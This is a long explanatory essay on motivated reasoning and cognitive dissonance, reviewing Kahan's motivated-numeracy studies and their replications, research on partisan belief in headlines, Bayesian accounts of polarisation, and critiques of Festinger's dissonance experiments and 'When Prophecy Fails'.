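| | Data show less crime with the ban | Data show more crime with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |
| Conservative Republicans | 3 | 21 |

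Numeracy helped people much more when the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues argue that this happens because people stop thinking once they reach an answer they like. Suppose the data show that the ban reduced crime, but at first glance they seem to show that it increased crime. A conservative likes that first answer and stops there, however good he is with numbers. A liberal dislikes it and looks again, and if she is numerate, she works out the percentages and finds the mistake.

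The gap between the two sides was therefore larger among numerate people. Partisans whose side the data supported were more likely than their opponents to read the same table correctly, by 45 percentage points among the highly numerate and 25 among everyone else. The researchers called this effect motivated numeracy.

The 20-point difference between those gaps is the evidence that skill makes bias worse, but its margin of error is plus or minus 16 points, so the true difference could be only 5 points. Unexpectedly, the average participant was also 26 points more likely to be right when the data showed more crime with the ban. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people in both parties expected the ban to fail. If expectations can shift answers that much, they might also account for part of the gap between the parties.

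Participants also answered an online survey that none of their friends would see. Identity-protective cognition can still explain their answers, but only if people protect their standing out of habit, even when nothing is at stake. The experiment varied the subject and the result, but not social pressure.

### Trying to repeat the result

Kahan and Peters repeated the experiment in 2017 with 1,596 people and found the effect again. Other researchers have mostly had less success.

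One early attempt led to a dispute about what counts as a replication. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people's politics biased their answers, but not that numerate people were more biased. They wrote that they had "failed to replicate" motivated numeracy. In emails that a statistics blog later published in the post *Failure of failure to replicate*, Kahan objected that their sample was far too small, and varied too little in numeracy and politics, to test his result. Ballarini agreed that they should have used another word. Sloman said they could have called it a "conceptual" replication, meaning a test of the same idea by a different method, but he stood by the claim, arguing that they had made up for the small sample by giving each person more problems.

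Kahan was right about this. Brandt (2017), in *Key Insight*, points out that Ballarini and Sloman started with 66 students, 1% of them conservative, and then had to exclude some. Giving each student more problems makes it easier to compare how people handle different problems, but motivated numeracy is a claim about differences between people, so testing it requires a large, varied sample. Ballarini and Sloman's more interesting finding is that when students had to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, the more numerate ones were more likely to choose the correct interpretation even when it contradicted their beliefs. That finding needs a larger test for the same reason.

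Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, showed the same numbers to 746 people, most of them British, but replaced the gun ban with a strict immigration policy meant to reduce radicalisation. People's politics again affected how well they read the table, but the researchers found no sign that numerate people were more polarised. They had planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money, so they could have missed a modest effect. Their numeracy test was also rather easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, which made it harder to pick out the most skilled people. Unlike in the original study, everyone had to spend about ten minutes researching the subject online before seeing the table.

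Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, set their analysis plan before collecting data. Later authors classify the result differently. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) lists the study among those that didn't find the effect, while Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count it as mixed. They counted one success (with 504 Australians, on climate change), six failures and three mixed results by independent researchers.

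Kahan and his co-authors had argued that failures to replicate their result might come from small or unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel designed to represent the US population, after checking with one of the original authors that it would be representative enough. They used the original study's numbers and five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

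People's politics biased how they read the table, making them 9 percentage points more likely to read it correctly when the answer suited their views. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer was welcome (the estimates were 0.111 and 0.110). On gun control, the subject of Kahan's original study, the bias was smaller among more numerate people, the opposite of what Kahan found. A welcome answer raised accuracy by 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and by only 2 among the more numerate. Taxation was the only subject on which the bias was larger among the more numerate, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant on either subject.

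This is the best test so far, and it counts heavily against the idea that numerate people are more biased in reading data. But it supports the more basic claim that politics affects how people read data. Stagnaro and colleagues also asked participants what they already believed about each policy. Controlling for these beliefs reduced the effect of politics only from 9 points to 8.

### Lazy or biased

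David Rand, one of the researchers behind that test, had already offered a different explanation. In "Lazy, not biased" (2019), he and Gordon Pennycook proposed that people believe false headlines mainly because they don't stop to think. Their evidence was that people who score well on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) are better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines suit their politics. If people used their reasoning ability to defend their side, high scorers should have been especially likely to believe false headlines that favored it.

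The evidence for "lazy" is good, but "not biased" depends on what counts as bias. Pennycook and Rand expected biased people to be worse at telling true from false when headlines were congenial, and they didn't find this. But Ruth, the invented Democrat, has a much lower acceptance threshold for headlines that favour her party, and by their test she is unbiased. The share of true headlines she accepts is 34 points higher than the share of false ones, whichever party the headlines favour.

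Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023), in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, describe how Batailler and colleagues reanalysed Pennycook and Rand's data. Reflective people did have higher truth sensitivity, as "Lazy, not biased" says. But people also had a much lower threshold for judging congenial headlines true, and reflective people were as biased in this way as anyone else.

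In those data, as in many studies of fake news, the false headlines came with a dubious source and the true ones with a mainstream source, so a reflective person might do well by checking the source. Gawronski and colleagues removed the sources and ran four new experiments with 2,423 people. Getting people to reflect more as they read raised their truth sensitivity, which is their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People who were more confident in their judgements were more biased. Truth sensitivity was unrelated to overall partisan bias. Both helped predict who believed false headlines, but partisan bias was the better predictor.

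Researchers disagree about whether a headline's truth or its political slant has more effect on belief. According to Stanford's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth*, a 2021 review concluded that whether a headline was true affected people's beliefs more than four times as much as whether it suited their politics. In *When politics trumps truth*, Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024) found that politics mattered more, in samples of 630 and 1,100 Americans. Neither result is likely to be a fixed fact about people, because the balance depends on which headlines researchers choose. Truth will matter a great deal if the false headlines are absurd, but politics will matter more if they are plausible and the headlines are strongly partisan.

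### What 256,337 judgements show

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) tested both accounts on much more data in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*. They combined the raw data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about headlines. Because they had every individual answer, they could estimate truth sensitivity and thresholds in a single model.

Their results partly support both sides. Higher CRT scores went with better discernment, one of the strongest effects they found (an estimate of 0.66, against an average discernment of 1.19). People were also more inclined to believe headlines that suited their politics, by 0.29, with no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans. This partisan bias was somewhat stronger in people with higher CRT scores, by 0.16. More years of education had no clear effect on discernment, so the link between CRT scores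 and discernment does not just reflect time spent in school.

A rough calculation shows how the effects of reflection combine. In signal detection theory, raising discernment by 0.66 moves true headlines 0.33 further above a reader's threshold and false ones 0.33 further below it. Reflective people were also more sceptical of headlines in general, which lowers both by 0.19. So their acceptance of false headlines falls by 0.52, and their acceptance of true ones rises by only 0.14.

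The extra partisan bias is much too small to cancel the 0.52, so reflective people should believe fewer falsehoods than other people, even falsehoods that suit them, as Pennycook and Rand said. But when a headline is true and unwelcome, the extra bias could cancel most or all of the 0.14. Reflection would then do little to help people accept unwelcome truths, which closely resembles Kahan's result with the gun data.

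Sultan and colleagues advise caution about the extra bias because it is small and some large studies have found none. The difference in tasks may explain some of the conflict. Kahan's table contains everything needed to read it correctly, but to judge a headline, people have to draw on what they already know about politics, and reflective people may do this more. If what they know comes mostly from their own side, they could look more partisan without having a stronger wish to protect that side.

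### Rejecting unwelcome truths

Partisan bias can lead people to believe falsehoods that favor their side or to reject truths that go against it. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng (2024) argue in *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* that rejecting these truths is much the bigger problem, although most public worry is about believing falsehoods.

In Hubeny and colleagues' study of 80 political headlines, participants had an average acceptance threshold of 0.38 overall and an average myside bias of 0.66. If the overall threshold is about halfway between the thresholds for each side, these were roughly 0.05 for congenial headlines and 0.71 for uncongenial ones, so people were close to neutral about claims they liked and very reluctant to accept claims they didn't. A person with these thresholds and the average truth sensitivity of 0.52 would believe about 38% of the congenial false headlines and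 reject about 67% of the uncongenial true ones.

How lopsided the errors are depends on how reluctant people are overall to say "true", which varies a great deal. When people have no overall leaning, the same partisan bias leads them to doubt true headlines and believe false ones about equally often. Sultan and colleagues found no overall tendency to say "true" or "false" across the 31 experiments they combined, though single studies leaned strongly one way or the other. They suspect that the choice of headlines is partly responsible, since researchers usually take false headlines from fact-checkers and true ones from mainstream news. However, Pfänder and Altay's larger, international collection of studies supports the view that people are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news.

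Two experiments in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, with 1,411 Americans, suggest that people set a high threshold for the other side's claims at least partly because of what they want to be true, and not only because of what they have learned. Participants favoured claims that suited an identity the researchers had assigned to them at random, even though the groups didn't differ in what they knew beforehand.

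## When unequal updating is what a rational person would do

People can give less weight to evidence against their beliefs without wishing for any particular conclusion. How much a report should change someone's belief depends on how much they trust its source, and people who disagree about a subject often also disagree about whom to trust on it.

### Half-trusting a source

Suppose the man who is 80% sure that his supplement prevents colds doesn't see the trial itself this time, only an article saying the supplement is useless. An honest source would publish this article with a probability of 0.2 if the supplement works and 0.8 if it doesn't. A source biased against supplements would publish it with a probability of 0.8 either way. He thinks the source is equally likely to be either kind.

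If the supplement works, the chance of seeing the article is the average of 0.2 and 0.8, which is 0.5. If it doesn't work, the chance is 0.8. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.8, or 0.625, so by Bayes' rule his odds fall from 4:1 to 2.5:1, and he is now 71% sure. By the same rule, a neighbour who was also 80% sure but trusts the source completely should fall to 50%.

The article also lowers the man's trust in the source. By the same rule, his estimate of the chance that it is honest falls from 50% to 29%. For a sceptic who was only 20% sure about the supplement, that estimate falls from 50% to 46%, so the two men now disagree about the source as well as the supplement. If the source then publishes an equally negative article about a new trial, the believer's confidence in the supplement drops only from 71% to 68%. Two such articles from a source he fully trusted would have lowered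 it to 20%.

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) generalizes this calculation. In its model, people update as if the evidence came from a mixture of the stated source and some other process. The weight on the stated source is their degree of trust in it, which is one half in this case. Someone who seems to break Bayes' rule may therefore be following it with less trust in the source than the experimenter assumed.

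The direction of a source's bias matters too. Suppose the article comes from a supplement company that is equally likely to be honest or biased in favour of supplements. A biased company would publish a negative article with probability 0.2, whether or not the supplement works. The likelihood ratio is now 0.4, so the man's confidence that the supplement works falls to 62% instead of 71%. People seem to reason this way. In two studies of political sources, *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* found that claims were more persuasive when they went against the source's own leaning. The Bayesian model it tested predicted the direction of people's judgements well, but not always the size of the effects.

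### When beliefs move in opposite directions

In these examples everyone moves towards the evidence, but by different amounts. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows when two people who follow Bayes' rule should move in opposite directions.

If two people agree about how the evidence comes about and differ only in their priors, and the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, they must share a likelihood ratio. The evidence then can't move their beliefs in opposite directions. It can if something else also affects the evidence and they disagree about that. For example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, and Bob thinks Jones is, so Alice becomes more confident that Smith is the better player and Bob becomes less confident.

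Jern and colleagues constructed a similar example based on the death penalty experiment by Lord and colleagues. Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts believe it does. Bob is 20% sure that it deters murder, but thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts believe it does. Both assume that a study has a 90% chance of reaching the correct answer if the experts are right, but only a 50% chance if they are wrong, because of the experts' bias.

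Alice and Bob then read one study against deterrence and one in favour. The chance of this pair of results is 25% if the experts are wrong (0.5 × 0.5) and 9% if they are right (0.9 × 0.1), so mixed results suggest that the experts are wrong. Alice and Bob each think the experts probably disagree with them, so both become more confident in their own view. Alice's confidence in deterrence rises from 80% to 88%, and Bob's falls from 20% to 12%.

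Jern and colleagues don't claim that the students in 1979 reasoned like this, and nobody asked those students what they thought the experts believed. The polarisation mostly disappears when researchers measure beliefs before and after people see the evidence, so there may be little to explain. But the example shows that polarisation wouldn't be proof of bias even if it were common.

Jern and colleagues tested whether people reason this way when they should by giving 417 people a medical puzzle. A chart showed how common four diseases were, two in each of two classes, and participants said which class a patient's disease probably belonged to. They then saw two conflicting test results. In one version, one test pointed to the most common disease and the other to the rarest, which belonged to the other class. The result pointing to the rarest disease was probably wrong, so participants should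 have become more certain of their first answer. When the researchers added that the tests couldn't both be accurate and asked which was more likely to be right, 43% did, compared with 22% in a control group whose test results favoured neither class. Without that question, the most common response was to become less certain. Jern and colleagues call this "qualified support" for their account, which seems fair, since many people didn't update as Bayes' rule requires.

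### Two philosophical defences of polarisation

Lord and colleagues accepted that people could judge a study to be worse because its result was implausible. The "sin", they said, was then using the discounted evidence to strengthen the belief that had justified discounting it. In the medical puzzle, though, Bayes' rule requires this second step.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly offered a different defence in 2008. People look harder for flaws in a study they disbelieve, much as scientists look harder at a surprising result than at an expected one. If they find a real flaw, the study supports its conclusion less strongly than it seemed to, and they would be wrong to ignore that. Two people who read the same pair of studies can end up with different evidence, because each has found the flaws in a different study.

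The main objection to Kelly's argument is that someone who has searched only one study for flaws should expect the other to have flaws too, and allow for them. The argument therefore works best for people who don't realise how uneven their scrutiny has been.

Kevin Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, thinks most rational explanations of polarisation don't address a harder problem, which is that people can often predict which way their opinions will move. A student who leaves a conservative town for a liberal university may expect to come home more liberal. On the standard Bayesian account, a rational person can't expect this, because their present confidence must equal the average of the confidence levels they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Before he reads the trial, for instance, the supplement user thinks there is a 32% chance that it will go against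 the supplement and leave him 50% sure, and a 68% chance that it will support the supplement and leave him about 94% sure. The weighted average is 80%, which is his present confidence. If it were higher, he should already be more confident.

In *Rational Polarization* (2023), Dorst argues that predictable polarisation can be rational, though he drops some standard assumptions to allow for it. His argument relies on ambiguous evidence, which leaves a person reasonably unsure how confident it should make them. Someone who finds a flaw in an argument has clear reason to trust it less, but someone who looks and finds none can't tell whether the argument is sound or they missed something, so their confidence in it rises only a little. A person who mostly examines the other side's arguments can therefore expect to drift further from that side, even if each search tends to make their beliefs more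 accurate.

Defenders of the standard assumptions can reply that anyone who foresees the drift in their beliefs should correct for it now. Even if Dorst is right about what is rational, we would still need evidence about actual partisans to show that they polarise for this reason.

### Why most experiments can't reveal a motive

If trust and background beliefs can produce the same behaviour as wanting a conclusion to be true, experiments have to separate these causes. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that the two most common designs often fail to do so. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary whether its conclusion suits the reader's politics. In the other, they attribute the same information to either the reader's own party or the opposing one.

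Both designs assign people at random, so they can show that the altered version changed people's answers, but not why. In Kahan's gun table, swapping the column headings changes both which answer a conservative would like to be true and which answer he expects, given what he has read about gun control. Likewise, changing the party behind a claim changes how much the reader trusts it. A person who cared only about accuracy could therefore answer differently in both cases.

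Studies that adjust for people's prior beliefs have had mixed results. *Reasoning about climate change* describes work in which the link between cognitive sophistication and partisan bias vanished after the adjustment. In Stagnaro and colleagues' study, adjusting barely reduced the effect of politics on how people read data. This second result counts in favour of motivated reasoning, but asking people's opinion of a policy doesn't capture everything they expect the data to show.

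Because of the same difficulty, no one can conclude that motives don't matter. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) argues that earlier research doesn't justify claims that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable, which is a weaker claim than saying it is rare.

### Experiments that try to isolate the motive

A clever way to tell bias from rational updating is to give people a message from which a rational person would learn nothing. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers, such as the number of murders per million people in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message came from either "True News",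 which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants had to say how likely it was to be from True News.

Someone who has guessed 50 murders per million thinks there is an even chance that the answer is higher. To them, True News and Fake News each have a 50% chance of sending the message "greater". The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message shouldn't change their opinion of its source. This is true however strong their views about Obama are, because their guess already reflects those views.

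Thaler analysed the answers of 987 people, about nine-tenths of whom preferred one party. These partisans thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't, roughly 62% against 53%. The difference appeared on eight of the nine political topics, was larger among stronger partisans, and was replicated in a new sample a year later. In terms of odds, people treated the fact that a message suited their party as evidence for it, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. This bias is real but moderate, and weaker than the evidence from a single decent trial.

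Thaler also paid for accuracy by giving participants a better chance of winning a $10 bonus when their answers were better. Payment matters because partisans sometimes flatter their party with survey answers they don't believe. People who only wanted to cheer for their side would have done so in their first guess and had no reason to move further. But the half of participants who guessed again were more likely to follow a welcome message than an unwelcome one.

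People may also guess hastily and then think of more points in their party's favour when the message appears, an explanation that is harder to exclude. Their original guess would then no longer be the midpoint of their beliefs when they judge the message. Thaler found that people spent about as long on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds), but that doesn't show what they were thinking about.

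In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, Kahan says the field hasn't settled whether money can neutralise motivated reasoning. He also defends unpaid experiments, arguing that they are meant to model how people behave in the real world (quoted in the blog post *Kahan and the Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*). That defence is reasonable, since citizens aren't paid to be right about gun control, but it doesn't make unpaid experiments any better at separating motives from trust. Thaler found a bias even when participants were paid.

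Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, object that signals such as Thaler's are unlike the information people meet in politics. Their own test uses real information and relies on the fact that multiplying by two likelihood ratios gives the same answer in either order. If learning which party supports a policy biases how people process the arguments, it should have more effect when it comes before the arguments than after.

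Little and Nunnari showed 1,500 Democrats and Republicans six real ballot proposals, each with a reason for or against it and a list of politicians on both sides. Endorsements from a person's own party influenced how they would vote more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. But endorsements had no more effect when they came before the reason than when they came after it. The researchers conclude that people may simply treat their party's support as a sign that a policy is good.

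In a second study, people were assigned to argue for or against a proposal. Those who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal if assigned to argue for it than against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Having a case to make seems to have been enough to bias how people took in the information, even with no political party involved.

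The first study could have missed some partisan bias. Democrats who liked a proposal already expected more of its endorsers to be Democrats, so any bias they had might have begun before they saw the endorsements. Little and Nunnari also chose proposals with supporters in both parties, which probably provoke weaker feelings than Thaler's questions about crime and race. They acknowledge that no design is likely to detect a motive that affects only people's priors.

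The motive is easier to see in an experiment without politics. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) had people judge which of two urns a coloured ball came from, given two possible accounts of what the urns contained. In some rounds, participants earned more if the ball came from a particular urn, which gave them a reason to hope it had. This raised their belief in that urn by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.4 points among the roughly 17% who tended to pick the best-fitting account and ignore the other, compared with 0.5 points among the majority, who weighed both accounts roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Wishful thinking may therefore do most harm when it leads someone to switch from one explanation to another. But Qiao notes that earlier experiments on good and bad news gave mixed results, and some found no bias towards good news.

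### Why the difference matters

If the supplement user distrusts the source, repeating its findings will barely change his mind. He needs evidence from someone he trusts, or from someone who has nothing to gain by saying it, such as the supplement company. Showing him how the researchers ran the trial might also help, because he could then judge the trial without relying on the source's honesty.

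If he wants the supplement to work, a more trustworthy source may only lead him to look for another objection. It might help more to reduce what he would lose by being wrong, or to show him the evidence before he has to defend the supplement. Little and Nunnari's second study supports showing the evidence first, though only for people who were assigned a side to argue.

Many people probably both distrust institutions and engage in motivated reasoning. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) found weaker motivated reasoning among people with more trust in institutions. This is only a correlation, but if trust does weaken motivated reasoning, institutions that earn it could reduce both problems. Institutions that attribute all resistance to motivated reasoning would have little reason to try to earn trust.

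## Cognitive dissonance and how well it has replicated

In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), the American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed a very general motive for reasoning towards a particular conclusion: people want to be rid of the discomfort of inconsistent thoughts. The theory became one of the most famous in psychology, but the evidence for it is weaker than that would suggest, and very little of that evidence comes from people facing proof that they are wrong.

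### The theory

Festinger called two thoughts dissonant if, setting aside everything else the person thinks, one implies the opposite of the other. The thoughts may be about the world, oneself or one's own behavior. For example, a smoker's knowledge that he smokes is dissonant with his knowledge that smoking damages his health. Festinger compared the resulting discomfort to hunger because people act to reduce it, and try harder the stronger it is.

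The smoker can stop smoking, which changes the behaviour. He can decide that the medical research is wrong, which changes the belief. He can add thoughts that support smoking, for instance by reading articles that criticise the research. Or he can tell himself that the risk isn't worth worrying about. Festinger also expected him to avoid reading anything that would make the discomfort worse.

The amount of dissonance around a thought depends on the thoughts that clash with it and the thoughts that fit it. If D is the total weight of the clashing thoughts and C the total weight of the fitting ones, dissonance rises with

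D / (D + C)

A person can therefore reduce dissonance without giving up any of the clashing thoughts, by adding enough fitting ones.

According to the theory, when evidence contradicts a belief, people change whichever thought resists change least, which may be the belief itself. A thought resists change if reality plainly supports it, or if many other thoughts depend on it. Someone who bought his first bottle of the cold supplement last week can easily accept the trial, but for the man who has been recommending it for ten years, accepting the trial would clash with what he has told people. The theory therefore predicts that the more people have acted on a belief, the more strongly they will resist evidence against it.

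This flexibility makes the theory hard to test. Unless researchers know beforehand which thought a person will change most easily, they can describe almost any response to evidence as a way of reducing dissonance.

### A dollar for a lie

The best-known dissonance experiment is about people who say something they don't believe. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had 71 male students at Stanford do two deliberately dull tasks. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of spools, and another half hour giving 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then said that his usual assistant couldn't come, and offered to hire the student to tell the next participant, a young woman, that the tasks had been fun. Some students were offered $1 and others $20, which would be more than $200 today. A control group did the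 tasks and told no lie.

Afterwards an interviewer, who didn't know which group a student was in, asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to 5. The control group averaged −0.45. Students who had lied for $20 averaged almost the same, −0.05, but those who had lied for $1 averaged 1.35.

The theory implies that a smaller reward changes opinion more than a bigger one. Suppose that "I found it boring" clashes with "I said it was fun" with a weight of 4. If $20 is a reason for lying with a weight of 12, the dissonance is 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25. If $1 is a reason with a weight of 1, the dissonance is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. (These weights are invented, and nobody has a way to measure them.) The students paid $1 had more discomfort, which they could reduce by deciding that the pegs hadn't been so bad.

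Each group had only 20 students after Festinger and Carlsmith excluded 11 people, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Five had become suspicious. The other six, four of them in the $1 group, had refused the job, told the woman the truth or tried to explain things to her afterwards. People who wouldn't lie about the tasks may well have been the ones who disliked them most. If all six had rated the tasks at −3, including them would lower the $1 group's average from 1.35 to about 0.6 and shrink the gap between the paid groups by a third.

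### Writing against one's own view

From the late 1960s, researchers mostly varied how much choice students had instead of how much they were paid. In this version of the experiment, students write an essay supporting something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter tells some of them to write it and reminds the others that they are free to refuse, though nearly everyone agrees. Students who were told to write have an excuse, like the students paid $20. Those who agreed freely don't, so they should feel more dissonance and shift their views further towards the essay's position.

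Dozens of small experiments seemed to confirm this. One by Croyle and Cooper in 1983, about banning alcohol on campus, had 10 students in each group and found a very large effect, with a d of 2.40. (Here d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, not the d′ of signal detection theory.) Two later reviews that pooled many such experiments found typical effects of 0.81 and 0.51.

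Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the 1983 experiment with improvements. A journal approved their plan before they collected data. They recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them after exclusions. At nearly all the laboratories the topic was a rise in tuition fees, and most students had given their opinion of it in a survey at least a week earlier.

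Students had up to five minutes to write arguments that a university committee would supposedly read. One group was asked to argue for the rise and told that taking part was "completely up to you". A second group was told to argue for it, with no mention of choice. A third group was also free to refuse, but was asked to write about other policies the university might look into.

| Average rating | Free to refuse, wrote for the rise | Told to write for the rise | Free to refuse, wrote on other policies |
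|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the rise afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions. The two groups who argued for the rise differed by d = −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), which rules out anything near the effects in the earlier literature. The result didn't vary noticeably between laboratories. Earlier researchers usually left out participants who hadn't followed the instructions, and the result stayed the same when Vaidis and colleagues did so too.

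Arguing for the rise did weaken students' opposition to it, compared with writing about something else. The difference was about half a point on the nine-point scale (d = 0.26), and these students still opposed the rise.

This change could be dissonance even if choice played no role, since Festinger's original theory was about inconsistency. As he would have expected, students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted and uncomfortable than those who didn't. But students who spent five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may have found some of them convincing. Those who wrote about other policies had no occasion to think of such reasons, so the comparison can't separate dissonance from ordinary persuasion. If discomfort drove the change, we might also expect the most uncomfortable students to have moved furthest, but they were less favourable to the fee rise than the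 others. That isn't decisive, because the researchers asked about discomfort at the end, when students who had already changed their minds may have remembered less of it.

### The dispute over choice

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, longtime dissonance researchers, objected that the students given no choice had felt too free. The students' average rating of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale and higher than in most earlier experiments. If these students also felt responsible for their essays, they would have felt dissonance too, and both groups would have changed their opinions by the same amount. The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that the pandemic, a nervous experimenter, the length of the essays or an unrelated task beforehand might have interfered.

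Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They found nine earlier experiments in which the group without a choice had felt even freer than in the replication, yet the researchers had interpreted the results as support for the theory. If masks or nerves had suppressed dissonance, they should also have suppressed the difference between arguing for the rise and writing about something else. If a short task beforehand can remove the effect, it would hardly ever occur in daily life, because people have nearly always just been doing something.

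Another group of critics, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), reanalysed the data in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* and found that students who argued for the rise moved towards it only if they reported a high degree of choice. Sleegers and colleagues replied that this is a correlation, and that students who hate higher fees may both feel less free while defending them and be less likely to change their minds. Random assignment is supposed to remove this ambiguity, and the comparison between randomly assigned groups showed no effect.

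These two defences are also hard to reconcile. If opinions shift gradually as people feel freer, a two-point gap in felt freedom should have produced at least a small difference between the groups. The Harmon-Joneses' objection is strongest if both groups had passed some threshold of freedom, but nobody has established where such a threshold lies.

Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2026) later asked, in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, why anyone would replicate a 1983 paper in which only one of two experiments had shown the effect on attitudes. That is a reasonable complaint about the choice of study, but in making it they also concede that the effect was unreliable from the start. They add that one replication can't refute the thousands of experiments that support dissonance theory in other ways. Sleegers and colleagues agree that they haven't disproved the theory.

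However, these experiments are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 studies that used the essay task and varied how much choice participants had. Apart from their own, these studies had about 17 people per group on average and 70 at most, and none had plans registered in advance. A study needs about 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. When small studies nearly all succeed, the most likely explanation is that many unsuccessful ones were never published.

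The Harmon-Joneses also point to a 2025 study of GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. After the model wrote an essay for one side, its stated opinions moved towards that side, and they moved further when the prompt had offered it a choice. The Harmon-Joneses suggest this may be the best proof that people show the effect, since the model must have picked up the tendency from people. But its training text presumably included a good deal about dissonance experiments, so it could have learned the pattern from psychologists' descriptions, whether or not people really behave that way.

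These students argued for something they opposed and moved slightly towards it. None of them had seen evidence against something they believed, so even a perfect replication would be weak evidence about why people hold on to a belief after seeing it contradicted. Festinger's evidence on that came from a very different study.

### When the flood didn't come

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife in suburban Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December. She said extraterrestrials had told her this by guiding her hand as she wrote, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University, and his wife Lillian. Festinger and two colleagues, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group along with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

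Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) tells how the group waited through the night for saucers that never came. Early in the morning Martin received a new message, saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been turning reporters away now telephoned the newspapers. Festinger and his colleagues had expected something like this. They predicted that believers who had given up a great deal and had each other's support wouldn't abandon the belief, but would try to convert other people, because each convert would give them another reason to think it was true.

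The book made the case famous, and scholars have since used it to explain the spread of early Christianity. Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar (not the philosopher of the same name who defended polarisation), went through the researchers' own notes, which had been sealed in an archive. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) disputes nearly everything in the story.

According to the book, the group made little effort to recruit anyone before the flood date. But the notes describe a long session before that date in which members tried to convince five teenage boys, "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids". The book also says that no publication printed Laughead's letter about the prophecy, but a magazine had printed it that September. If the group was recruiting all along, its calls to the newspapers don't show that the failed prophecy made it start recruiting.

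The researchers also took an active part in the group. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to appear, he pressed the members to admit it, mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead's answer sounds like a textbook case of dissonance: "I've given up just about everything. I've cut every bridge." Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened at once and started writing the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer faked messages from extraterrestrials for a member of the group. Because the researchers interfered so much, nobody can say what the believers would have done by themselves.

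The new faith didn't last long either. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting and no leadership, and the group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a flying saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Charles Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. Martin went on to teach new followers for decades, but she never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her teachings.

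The Harmon-Joneses think critics overstate the importance of the break-up. They write that the original theory doesn't imply that people always believe more strongly after a disappointment, or that the stronger belief lasts forever. This is a fair defence of the theory but not of the book, which described the faith of Martin and the Laugheads as "firm, unshaken and lasting".

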